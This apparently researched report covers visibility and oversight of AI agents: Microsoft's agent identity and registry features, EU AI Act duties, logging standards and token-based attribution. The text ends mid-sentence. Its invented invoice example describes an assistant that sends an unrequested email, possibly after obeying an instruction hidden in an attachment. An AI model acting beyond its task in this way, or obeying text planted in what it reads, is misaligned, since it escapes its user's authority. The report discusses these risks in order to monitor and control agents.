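# Transparency requirements for AI agents: what users and administrators should be able to see

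## What it means for an AI agent to be visible

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal that someone gave it. While a chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, an agent can find the invoice in a mailbox and pay it. People now let agents read files, send messages, spend money and run commands, often without watching them. Software makers, employers and legislators have begun to ask that this activity be "visible".

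In this report, an AI agent is visible to someone if they can find out which agent did what, with which data and on whose authority, early enough to do something about it. The two people who matter most here are the user, on whose behalf the agent acts, and the administrator, who manages an organisation's software and answers for its security and compliance.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text, and the program around it carries out any actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the word "scaffolding" for the surrounding prompts, memory and tool access. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools, such as "read an email" or "make a payment". The model replies with an answer or with a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The program carries out the tool call, adds the result to the text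 so far and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. This loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it.

The model never accesses the bank account directly. Each action passes through ordinary software, which can record, delay or refuse it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can design agents to produce detailed records of their own activity automatically, which makes an agent's actions in some ways easier to follow than a human agent's. But it also says that visibility remains limited, partly because agents operate too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring.

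The pieces are usually on different machines. With most commercial assistants, the model runs in a data centre. The surrounding program may run there too, or on the user's laptop. The mailbox is on the mail provider's servers, and the payment happens at the bank. Each of these parties sees a different part of the agent's activity. Chan and colleagues call the company that operates an agent and serves it to users the deployer. They note that the deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool's provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware has no deployer, so the tool providers are the only outsiders who see anything.

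Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that spares developers from writing a separate connection for every pair of agent and tool. This shared route is also a convenient place to check what agents do. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes such a checkpoint for Windows. Agents look up tools in a registry on the device, and all traffic between an agent and a registered tool goes through a proxy that verifies the caller and enforces permissions. The proxy doesn't cover activity that bypasses it, and Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can skip such interfaces and use a website the way a person would.

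An agent can also start other agents, for instance by calling copies of itself to handle parts of a task. Each sub-agent may itself malfunction, and stopping the first agent may not stop the others. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

### An invented example

Suppose someone at a small firm tells an assistant to pay the three invoices due this week. The assistant makes 20 tool calls. It reads 12 emails, opens 4 attachments, makes 3 payments totalling 1,840 euros and sends a supplier 1 email that nobody asked for.

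The payments may be correct, and the email may be a polite note that the money is on its way. The agent has still overreached, because overreach is any action beyond the task the user gave, whether or not it does harm. Without an explanation, the user also won't know why three invoices required four attachments.

### Microsoft's promise of February 2026

Microsoft made the best-known promise of visibility for agents on personal computers on 9 February 2026, when it announced a Windows programme called User Transparency and Consent. *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) begins with the problem of ordinary apps overriding users' settings and installing extra software without their awareness or consent. Windows will ask users before an app accesses files, the camera or the microphone, as smartphones do. The announcement extends the idea to AI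 agents in one sentence, which says that Microsoft expects apps and agents to meet "higher transparency standards" that give users and IT administrators better visibility into how both behave.

The first principle, "system-enforced transparency", means that users can see which apps have access to sensitive resources and can revoke that access. The second, "user-centric consent", means that users get clear prompts to grant or deny access and can change their minds later. The third, "thoughtful rollout", means working in phases, starting by letting users and administrators see how apps and agents behave, while existing well-behaved apps keep working.

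Microsoft's principles lack detail as a specification. The first two concern apps, and only the third mentions agents. Microsoft did not say what an agent must disclose, in what form or by what date, or what happens to an agent that falls short. Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* (2026), an outside report from the next day, gives no further detail on the standards.

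By late 2026 the smartphone-style controls had reached testers. In August Windows Central's *Windows 11 is finally fixing a major desktop app privacy flaw* reported that an experimental version of Windows let users block the camera and microphone for individual desktop programs such as Chrome or Discord, a change Microsoft had left out of its release notes. On 30 October Huculak (2026), in *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade*, reported that the controls were officially available in the Beta test channel and now covered location too. A program must ask permission the first time it tries to use the camera, microphone or location, but programs that already had access keep it. Pplware's *Windows 11* found no official date for a general release. BGR's *20 Cool New Upgrades Your Windows 11 PC Is Getting* (2026) does not mention the controls among its picks from the November update, though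 it does not claim to list everything.

Even with this simple kind of visibility, users may not be able to identify a program from the name shown. Some programs work through shared Windows components, so the user may see that "COM Surrogate", one of Pplware's examples, used the microphone. Windows marks others "Unsigned" because it cannot verify who published them.

Administrators could see more, mostly through Agent 365, a separate Microsoft service for registering and managing an organisation's agents. Microsoft (2026) reported that more than 50 million agents were registered between the service's launch in May and 17 November. For an agent from a connected platform, an administrator can see what it is, where it came from, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, administrators can also see the request the agent received, what it did, which models, tools or other agents it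 called, and whether it succeeded.

Windows also gained Execution Containers, which limit what an agent on the device may do. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced them in June. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, users can make particular files read-only for agents and restrict agents' access to the browser, screen capture and location.

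Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, reviewed Microsoft's November announcements on device management and found that almost everything was in preview, some of it open only to selected customers. One exception was a "learning" mode that lets administrators watch what an agent does before they block anything. He also noted that Microsoft had not explained what counts as an agent for the feature that discovers agents on company devices.

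Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha 'mãos' no Windows* (2026) reported in November that Microsoft had launched an AI Transparency Initiative with the US standards institute NIST and 40 organisations, to define open standards for agents that outsiders can verify and audit. The report does not connect these standards with those of February.

In the invoice example, the controls for ordinary users miss most of what matters. The assistant needs the mailbox and the payment service, and the user gave it both. Permissions of this type only determine what a program can access. The assistant sent the unrequested email using access it already had, so no switch in the settings would have revealed it.

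### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues had given the idea more structure two years earlier, in a paper for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom people use AI agents, and distinguished it from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why a system generated a particular output. They wrote mainly for regulators and researchers and focused on agents already in use, because tests before release cannot show what happens once users add their own tools and instructions. They assessed three kinds of measures for increasing visibility.

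The first is the agent identifier, which tells other parties that an agent is involved and possibly which one. On a request to a bank, it could be a short header like the ones web browsers send. Its designers must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent or just says "an agent". An identifier can also lead to a file called an agent card, with details such as the agent's goals, permissions, developer and user. In the invoice case, the bank would know that software had ordered the three payments and whom to ask about them.

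Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, usually with other software, and flagging or stopping the bad ones. It doesn't require keeping a record. It suits clear rules, because the monitor has to decide at once. In a shorter summary also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan gives the example of flagging transactions above a certain amount for the user to review. A limit of 1,000 euros per payment would catch at most one of the three payments, which total 1,840 euros. It would not catch the email to the supplier, because sending an email breaks no obvious rule.

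Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that people can examine them later. Someone reading the log would find the email if the log covers outgoing messages. Logs can range from occasional summaries to a record of every step. Chan and colleagues argue that some should be kept long after the agent is retired, because certain harms only appear after a long time or across many cases. Their example is an agent that hires staff for years with a bias that no single decision reveals.

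All three measures work best where a deployer sits in the middle, but that position also makes them dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents becomes information about their users, which a deployer or a government could use for surveillance. A full log of the invoice task, for example, contains 12 emails. The researchers suggest collecting less where the risk is low and giving each party only the detail its purpose requires: totals for some, records without names for others, and identifiable records only on request and for a compelling reason.

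Chan and colleagues also worry about concentration of power. For agents without a deployer, the obvious enforcers are the companies that rent out computing power and the providers of tools. A bank, for example, could turn away any agent that lacks an identifier from an approved source. But a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, and monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If useful services accept only approved agents, users may have to take an agent that serves them badly or logs everything they do. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and free, open tools for issuing identifiers, and they do not recommend that anyone adopt the three measures at once. They add that visibility is not enough by itself, since the people an agent harms may know exactly what happened and still have no power to intervene.

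### Six questions

Neither Microsoft's promise nor the 2024 definition specifies what the person at the small firm should be able to find out. It helps to break visibility into questions someone could ask of an actual system.

- Which agent acted? The bank statement shows three payments from the firm's account, and the same lines would appear if she had made them herself. Microsoft has introduced an agent ID distinct from the user's for this reason.
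- What could it reach? The whole mailbox, perhaps, or one folder of invoices. An administrator can answer this before the agent has done anything.
- What did it do? Twenty tool calls, in order, with their results.
- Who authorised it? The user asked for the payments. She may also have agreed, when she set the assistant up, that it could send email. That agreement covers the tool, and it is a stretch to say that it covers this message.
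- Why did it do that? The purpose of the payments is plain from the instruction. The reason for the email is harder to establish. Perhaps one of the 12 emails contained the line "please confirm once paid" and the model treated it as an order. Here the question runs into explainability, which Chan and colleagues set aside.
- Can anyone undo it? A bank can sometimes stop a transfer for a short while. The supplier has the email for good. The reversible decisions that Microsoft promised are, as far as its announcement spells them out, decisions about permissions: a user can withdraw access, which does not bring any money back.

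The user needs only some of these answers, and she needs them quickly. Before each payment goes out, she wants to see the payee and the amount. Right after the payments, she wants to know that three went out and that the assistant also wrote to a supplier. A single list of all 20 calls would bury the message to the supplier among the emails the assistant read. If the bank can stop a wrong payment only on the day it is made, a report next month would come too late, even if it were accurate.

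The administrator may look after hundreds of agents and was probably not watching this one. Before the task, she decides what the assistant may access and who is responsible for it. An auditor or an unhappy supplier may ask questions months later, and then she needs a complete record of the sequence of events, with times and accounts, that does not depend on the user's memory. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* offers IT and security teams a view of what an agent did, which tools it used and which resources it accessed. If an attachment contained a hidden instruction to write to the supplier, the administrator has to find out immediately which other employees' assistants opened the same file, and no single user can tell her that.

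The administrator has less claim to the contents of the 12 emails, one of which might be from the user's doctor. Chan suggests that in some cases it may be enough to record that an agent used a tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. Such a log would show the administrator that the assistant had emailed a supplier, but she would have to ask the user what the email said or have a right to open the mailbox.

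## Establishing what the law requires

In the European Union, most of the duties come from the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Conventus Law notes that the Act never uses the word "agent". *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the European Commission's help site, explains that an agent usually consists of a general-purpose model with some kind of interface. This makes it an AI system, so the existing rules for AI systems apply and agents need no category of their own.

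The duties therefore depend on what an agent does and who is responsible for it. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Smith compares two agents built on the same technology. One screens CVs and falls under the Act's heavy rules for high-risk systems, while the other summarises meeting notes and only has to meet the transparency rules. To work out which duties apply, an organisation has to establish whether it is the agent's provider or deployer, whether the agent deals directly with people, and whether the agent's use is high-risk.

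### Provider or deployer

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Chan and colleagues used "deployer" to mean the company that operates an agent. Under the Act, that company is normally the provider, and the small firm that uses the invoice assistant is the deployer.

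The employee who gave the instruction is neither a provider nor a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), staff who act under an organisation's instructions and control don't count as separate deployers. Someone who uses an assistant for purely private purposes has no deployer duties either, though the assistant's maker still has a provider's duties.

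A firm that builds its own assistant and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. A firm that modifies a system it has bought, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. Releasing the system as open-source software does not remove the transparency duties.

### Telling people that they face an AI

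Those duties are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) notes that providers of systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to do this. Deployers' duties under Article 50 concern deepfakes, unreviewed texts on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, so they do not apply to a firm that has an assistant pay its invoices.

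The guidelines, which the Commission published on 20 July 2026, address agents directly. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact once customers deploy it. When they can't, the Commission expects them to build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

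The duty to name the person or firm behind the agent has the weaker legal basis. Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Conventus Law observed that the draft published in May went further than the Act, because providers would have to plan for disclosure wherever contact with a person was plausible, even if not certain. Ignoring the guidelines would still be risky for a provider, since the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce Article 50. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

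These rules cover the email that the invoice assistant sent to a supplier. The assistant wrote and sent it, and the supplier can reply, so the supplier is interacting directly with an AI. The rules apply even though nobody asked for the email. The Commission gives a label at the top of an agent's email as one example of a suitable notice, and the label here should also name the firm. A signature such as "your assistant" would be too vague, and a notice in the terms and conditions or in invisible metadata would not be enough by itself. If the employee had reviewed the draft and sent it herself, the supplier would have been dealing with her, and the duty to disclose an AI would not have applied.

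Article 50 does not oblige the assistant to identify itself to the bank, because the three payments pass from one program to another without reaching a person. The Act lets the parties decide whether to attach an agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed. The Commission does, however, mention the EU's digital identity wallets as one place to store verifiable statements of an agent's identity and authority.

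The employee might not need a notice, because Article 50 makes an exception where the interaction with an AI is obvious. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It applies the exception to an internal assistant for properly trained staff who know they are using AI, but not to systems open to a general public that includes children or others who may not recognise an AI. The maker of an assistant that anyone can buy therefore can't rely on the exception.

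Relying on staff training has also become riskier for providers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It replaced organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough with a duty to take measures to support that understanding. The provider must demonstrate that the exception applies, and it now has less reason to assume that a customer's staff are well trained.

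Article 50 mostly requires disclosure to outsiders. The supplier can see from the label that an AI wrote the email, but the employee isn't informed that the email exists. Two passages of the Commission's guidelines come closer to what she needs. The Commission says that agents should identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, and that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. Neither passage calls for a list of what the agent did. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) adds that an agent's intermediate steps, such as its reasoning, need no marking if no person is meant to see them. An assistant could therefore comply fully with Article 50 even if the employee only learned of the email from the supplier.

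### High-risk uses

The Act's requirements for logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other high-risk group is AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that pays a firm's invoices is in neither group.

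Suppose the same firm advertises a job and has an agent read the applications, rank the candidates and write to those it rejects. Filtering applications is an Annex III use. Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision, but Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* argues that this exemption is hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself. The firm can't avoid the rules by using its general-purpose assistant instead, because under Article 25 an organisation that turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider.

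| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products) |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions, including how to collect and interpret the logs | As for Article 12 |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | As for Article 12 |
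| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | As for Article 12 |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform workers and people subject to its decisions | As for Article 12 |
| 50 | Provider; deployer for some content and systems | Tell people they face an AI, and mark or label certain AI content | 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 |
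| 86 | Deployer | Explain individual decisions based on an Annex III system to the people affected | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight as reasons for changing the Act. Older guides, including Help Net Security's, still list August 2026 as the deadline for Annex III systems.

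It is unclear whether people can already rely on Article 86, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises as a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. The amended text of *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A rejected candidate who asks for an explanation today therefore has an arguable but uncertain case, so a cautious employer would make sure it could explain its decision.

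From December 2027, the recruitment agent's provider must supply a system that logs events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for the logs: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, tracking its performance after sale, and letting deployers monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results. The recruitment agent's provider must work out which events to log for the three purposes.

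*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical records would not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI make decisions together. A log can include all the inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors and still miss a failure in how people delegated the work or exercised oversight. For example, it might show that a recruiter accepted the agent's ranking of 200 candidates, but not whether she examined any of them. The warning about what such a log can prove is sensible, but the paper's reading of the law is less secure, because the Act requires a record of the human reviewers only in the biometric case.

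The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the firm's own duties. The firm must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and give them the support they need. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must also tell candidates that they are subject to a high-risk system, which is a separate duty from labelling the rejection email. An employer that deploys such a system at the workplace must first inform affected workers and their representatives, which would matter if existing staff applied for the job.

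None of these duties applies to the invoice assistant. If one of its payments went wrong, no provision of the AI Act would have required anyone to keep a record of its 20 tool calls. The Act's categories are based on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an error in a firm's own accounts usually threatens none of these, even though losing 1,840 euros could hurt a small firm more than a badly ranked CV. The firm may still need records for other reasons. Smith lists eight other EU instruments that can apply to agents, including rules on cybersecurity and product liability, along with sector laws such as those on payment services.

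### The unfinished logging standards

Providers have no finished standard to follow when building a compliant log. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft standards on subjects including logging, transparency and human oversight. These standards are meant to translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones.

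CEN-CENELEC published the European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, in May 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It covers how to identify the events to log and how to store and protect the records. According to its cover, the draft is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. ISS (2026), Serbia's standards institute, lists 28 May as the start of the formal consultation and 27 July as its scheduled end.

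The draft standard refers to an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common capabilities for logging events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft stage and that neither standard was complete. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version, less than six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

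The separate draft standard for transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further behind. ISS lists it as a project approved only in March 2026. A company that buys a recruitment agent before these standards are final can ask the supplier which draft it followed, but the answer won't prove that the logs will comply.

### What the rules leave open for agents

The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary". In its FAQ, it says the AI Office, its department for enforcing parts of the Act, is monitoring developments and has called for bids to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

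Smith is more critical. He and eight co-authors found, in a working paper on agents under EU law, that the draft standards only partly address four problems: cybersecurity, human oversight, transparency when several parties take part in a chain of actions, and behaviour that changes while the agent is in use. The Commission has since dealt with part of the transparency problem in its July guidelines, where it expects agents to identify themselves to third parties and name whoever they act for. The guidelines only interpret Article 50, so they don't resolve the other three problems.

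Smith argues that checking afterwards may not be enough when an action is irreversible, such as sending an external email or making a financial transaction. Instructing the model is not enough either. An agent that only needs to summarise emails should have no function for sending or deleting them, because a limit in the surrounding software holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions. The invoice assistant could not have written to the supplier if it had lacked a sending function.

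Smith's most far-reaching conclusion is that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Drift is a change in behaviour that nobody planned, which can happen when an agent combines tools in new ways or keeps memories from one session to the next. For example, the recruitment agent might remember which candidates the firm preferred in the spring and rank the autumn's applicants accordingly. If its provider can't detect the change, it can't show that the agent still behaves like the system it assessed before sale. Smith's reasoning is strong for agents with a lasting memory, but no court has tested it. The requirements do not bind the recruitment agent's provider until December 2027.

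Data protection authorities have given more concrete advice on agents. Smith reports that Spain's authority published 71 pages of guidance in February 2026 and that the Dutch authority followed soon after. Under the Spanish guidance's "rule of 2", an agent should have human oversight if it combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals. The invoice assistant combines all three if it works unsupervised, because it reads emails from outsiders, has access to a mailbox that may contain private messages, and sends money and messages by itself. The AI Act places only light requirements on the same assistant.

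### Agent logs as records of staff

The surveillance that Chan and colleagues warn of could also happen inside a firm. An employer could learn from the log of the invoice task when the employee gave the instruction and who had written to her. Over several months, such logs could show how quickly she works and how often she corrects the agent.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an agent processes personal data, and Smith thinks nearly every agent does. He notes that the ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications when an agent reads emails or messages. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a specific purpose for collecting personal data and may collect only what that purpose requires. An employer that keeps agent logs to investigate security incidents can't simply start using them to judge who works fastest.

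The AI Act's logging duties do not override these limits. Even for high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. Where the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to the people whose data an organisation processes, the deployer must use the provider's instructions to prepare it. Under the Commission's guidelines, giving the notice required by Article 50 does not remove the duty to inform people about the use of their data. For example, telling an employee that her assistant is an AI does not tell her that her manager can read its logs.

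Article 26's duty to inform workers covers only high-risk systems, so it does not cover the invoice assistant. But Annex III lists AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. If the employer feeds the assistant's logs into another AI system that scores the staff, that second system is high-risk, and from December 2027 the employer must inform the workers and their representatives before using it. A manager who reads the logs herself does not trigger this duty, although the GDPR still applies.

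The rules may also differ between countries. Article 2(11) of the Act allows member states to give workers more protection (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company with offices in several member states should check national employment law before it gives all its administrators the same access to agent logs.

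## Telling the agent's actions from the user's

A manager who reads the log of the invoice task will probably assume the employee wrote to the supplier, because the entry has her name on it. But if the assistant used her login, the log can't show which of them acted. The employee may have to answer for the assistant's email, and she could also blame the assistant for a message she wrote herself. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a help page for Windows, sets the goal that an agent's actions be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". It calls this non-repudiation, a security term for evidence that prevents people from credibly denying what they did.

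### Borrowing the user's login

When the employee signs in to her mail, the mail service gives her browser a token, a piece of data that proves she has signed in. The browser sends the token with every later request so she doesn't have to retype her password. An assistant that uses her login either sends a token like this or works in a browser window where she is already signed in.

To write to the supplier, the assistant sends the mail service a message and the token. The service checks that the token is valid and that the employee may send email. It then sends the message and logs her account, the time and the action.

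The log entry for a message the agent sent would look the same if the user had pressed "send" herself. Sometimes the log also includes a network address, which can help, since a message from a data centre at three in the morning is unlikely to be hers. Many services also give each connected program its own token and log the program's name. But an assistant that runs on her laptop and clicks through her browser leaves the same traces as she does, and the program's name is little help if she and the agent both use that program.

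An assistant that uses an employee's login also gets all of her access. To stop it quickly, the administrator may have to lock the employee out too. In November 2026 Microsoft announced controls that restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps her access. This only works if the agent and the employee have separate identities.

### Giving the agent its own account

When an agent signs in with its own account, the log records its actions under the agent's name. But if 30 employees share the agent, the log doesn't show which of them it was working for. The access token has to identify both the agent and the person it is acting for.

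To get such a token, the assistant first needs the employee's approval to use her mailbox. It then proves its own identity to the organisation's sign-in service, for example with a certificate. The sign-in service checks both and issues a token that names the employee and the assistant. OAuth, the standard behind most requests to let an app use an account, has had a format for this since 2020, in an extension called Token Exchange. The "sub" field (for subject) identifies the employee and the "act" field (for actor) identifies the assistant. The mail service still has to copy both fields into its log.

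| Arrangement | Who appears in the mail log | What remains unclear | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The employee | Whether she or the assistant acted | Block her account, or find and revoke the token the assistant uses |
| Agent's account alone | The assistant | Which employee it acted for | Block the assistant's account |
| Agent's account with a token naming both | The assistant, on behalf of the employee | Whether she asked for this particular email | Block the assistant's account or withdraw her approval |

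Even the token that names both parties proves only that the employee let the assistant use her mailbox. The token would be the same whether or not she requested the email.

### Agent accounts on a Windows PC

Microsoft has been testing a form of separate agent accounts in Windows since late 2025. According to its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls through programs as a person would, runs under an agent account instead of the logged-on user's. It works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user does something else. Microsoft lists as a known issue the side effect that a user who shuts down the PC while Copilot is busy may see a warning that someone else is still using the PC.

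The user can share folders with the agent's account much as she would with a colleague's. Copilot can request access to six of her personal folders, including Documents and Downloads. It can also open any folder that is accessible to all users of the device and, by default, use any program installed for all of them. An administrator who checks only what the user has granted will therefore underestimate what the agent can reach. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the device.

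Agents look up tools in the on-device registry, which lists what Microsoft calls connectors. These are MCP servers, programs that let an agent work with an app or a set of files. Before a connector can be listed, its developer must sign it, so that Windows can verify where it came from, and declare the minimum capabilities it needs. Microsoft gives each connector its own identity, and administrators can read event logs of connector calls in the workspace, errors and changes to the registry. Users and developers can view and manage connectors with a command-line tool. Administrators can't use the registry as a list of every agent on the PC, although Microsoft's documentation calls it an "agent registry".

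The agent account separates the agent from the user only on the PC. If the agent signs in to the firm's webmail as the employee, the mail service attributes the agent's actions to her. The local account needs a link to an identity that online services recognise. In October 2025 Microsoft said that support for Entra, its sign-in service for organisations, was coming soon. A year later, its post *Microsoft Execution Containers* still said that Entra support to help distinguish agents' activity from users' on Windows was coming soon.

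The containers limit what an agent on the device may do, but an organisation using them could still be unable to tell the agent's actions from the user's. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) described two types of container in the July preview. Session isolation separates the agent from the user's desktop and clipboard and gives each session its own identity, which administrators can use for auditing. Process isolation restricts the files and network resources that AI-generated code can reach, but the article mentions no separate identity for it.

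### Agent identities across an organisation

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets an administrator create an identity for an agent, decide what it may access and block its sign-ins if the agent appears risky, as Entra does for staff. Microsoft provides separate policy templates for agents that act on behalf of a user and for agents that act autonomously. An agent that checks a shared invoice mailbox every night, for example, is autonomous, and no user's name would appear in its token.

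Someone must still be responsible for such an agent, so Entra lets organisations assign each identity a sponsor. If the sponsor changes jobs or leaves, an automated workflow can transfer the agent to someone else. Otherwise, an agent could keep paying invoices long after everyone who knew its purpose had left.

In November Microsoft also began automatically giving Entra identities to agents built on other companies' connected platforms, including those of Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It planned to finish in December.

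Several parts of this system are still previews, which Microsoft may change before release:

| Feature | Latest status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Windows agent accounts and workspace | Preview, December 2025 | Microsoft |
| On-device registry | Public preview, November 2025 | Microsoft |
| Execution Containers | Released, October 2026 | *Microsoft Execution Containers* |
| Entra support for telling local agents from users | Announced but not released, October 2026 | *Microsoft Execution Containers* |
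| Entra Agent ID | Released | Microsoft |
| Agent 365 | Released, May 2026 | Microsoft |
| Automatic Entra identities for other vendors' agents | Preview, November 2026 | Microsoft |

An organisation can buy an identity system for the agents it runs on a supported platform. For an assistant on an employee's own PC, the organisation should test which name appears in the mail log.

### Building an inventory

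An administrator can apply these controls only to agents she knows about. When Microsoft (2025) announced Agent 365, its registry covered agents with an Entra identity and agents that an organisation chose to register. Microsoft planned to add "shadow agents", which staff use without the IT department's knowledge.

Agents on the organisation's own cloud platforms are the easiest to add. The administrator connects a platform once, and Agent 365 copies its list of agents. Microsoft started with Amazon's and Google's clouds. This method finds agents that the company never registered individually, but only on connected platforms.

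Finding agents on laptops requires searching the devices. In May Microsoft (2026) could look for only one agent, OpenClaw, and only for customers in an early-access programme, who could see which devices it was running on and block common ways of starting it. By November, Burgerhout reported, Intune, Microsoft's device management service, could mark a device with an unapproved agent as noncompliant, and Entra would then block that device from company data. That feature was in preview, and Microsoft had not explained how it finds agents. Microsoft's security software, Defender, already offered protection for a published list of local agents while they run, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and the ChatGPT desktop app. Burgerhout could not tell whether the two features use the same detection method.

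Independent research has found one such method in a different part of Windows. Gerke, in *Windows 11 überwacht verwendete KI-Agenten*, reports that the developer Xusheng Li found a component that recognises agents by the names of their program files. Its list covers four command-line agents and five desktop agents. The component notes only whether each one ran during a given period, and the results go into optional diagnostic data for Microsoft, so administrators don't get an inventory from it.

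Any detector that relies on such a list will miss an agent that is too new to be on it or whose file someone has renamed. It will also miss an agent that runs inside a browser, because it detects only Chrome or Edge. If an employee uses her phone to give a web-based assistant access to her work mailbox, a search of her laptop won't find the assistant. To find agents like these, the administrator can check browser extensions and the list of outside apps that have permission to use company mailboxes.

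It is hard to say how many agents registries miss. Microsoft says the first preview of Entra Agent ID showed that few organisations knew how many agents they had. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no figure and sells a product meant to solve the problem. Its count of more than 50 million registered agents shows how widely organisations use the registry, but not how many agents remain unregistered.

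An administrator can estimate the share of agents that are registered herself by inspecting a random sample of laptops and comparing the results with the registry. Suppose she finds 12 agents, 9 of them registered. That is three-quarters, but with so few agents the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The estimate also leaves out any agents that her inspection missed.

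Administrators can't always control the agents they find. In a May question session that Perina (2026) announced, Microsoft's Lou Adesida said there was "a significant delta between monitoring and control". Agent 365 can show many types of agents, but full control depends on whether an agent has an identity and how well it connects to the system.

### Tracing an action through several agents

Suppose the invoice assistant delegates its correspondence to a sub-agent, which emails the supplier. If the sub-agent uses the assistant's token, the mail log lists the assistant, and nobody can see that a second agent was involved. If the sub-agent signs in with its own unlinked account, the log lists the sub-agent but neither the assistant nor the employee.

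The Token Exchange format can preserve the chain by placing one "act" field inside another. The outer field would name the sub-agent, which is acting now, and the inner one would name the assistant. The employee would remain the subject. This works only if the assistant's program requests a new token for the sub-agent. If it passes on its own token instead, the chain leaves out the sub-agent.

A complete chain of names is still not enough. The employee may have used the same two agents for five tasks that day, and all five would produce the same chain. To trace the email to the original request, the programs around the agents need to pass on or save these identifiers:

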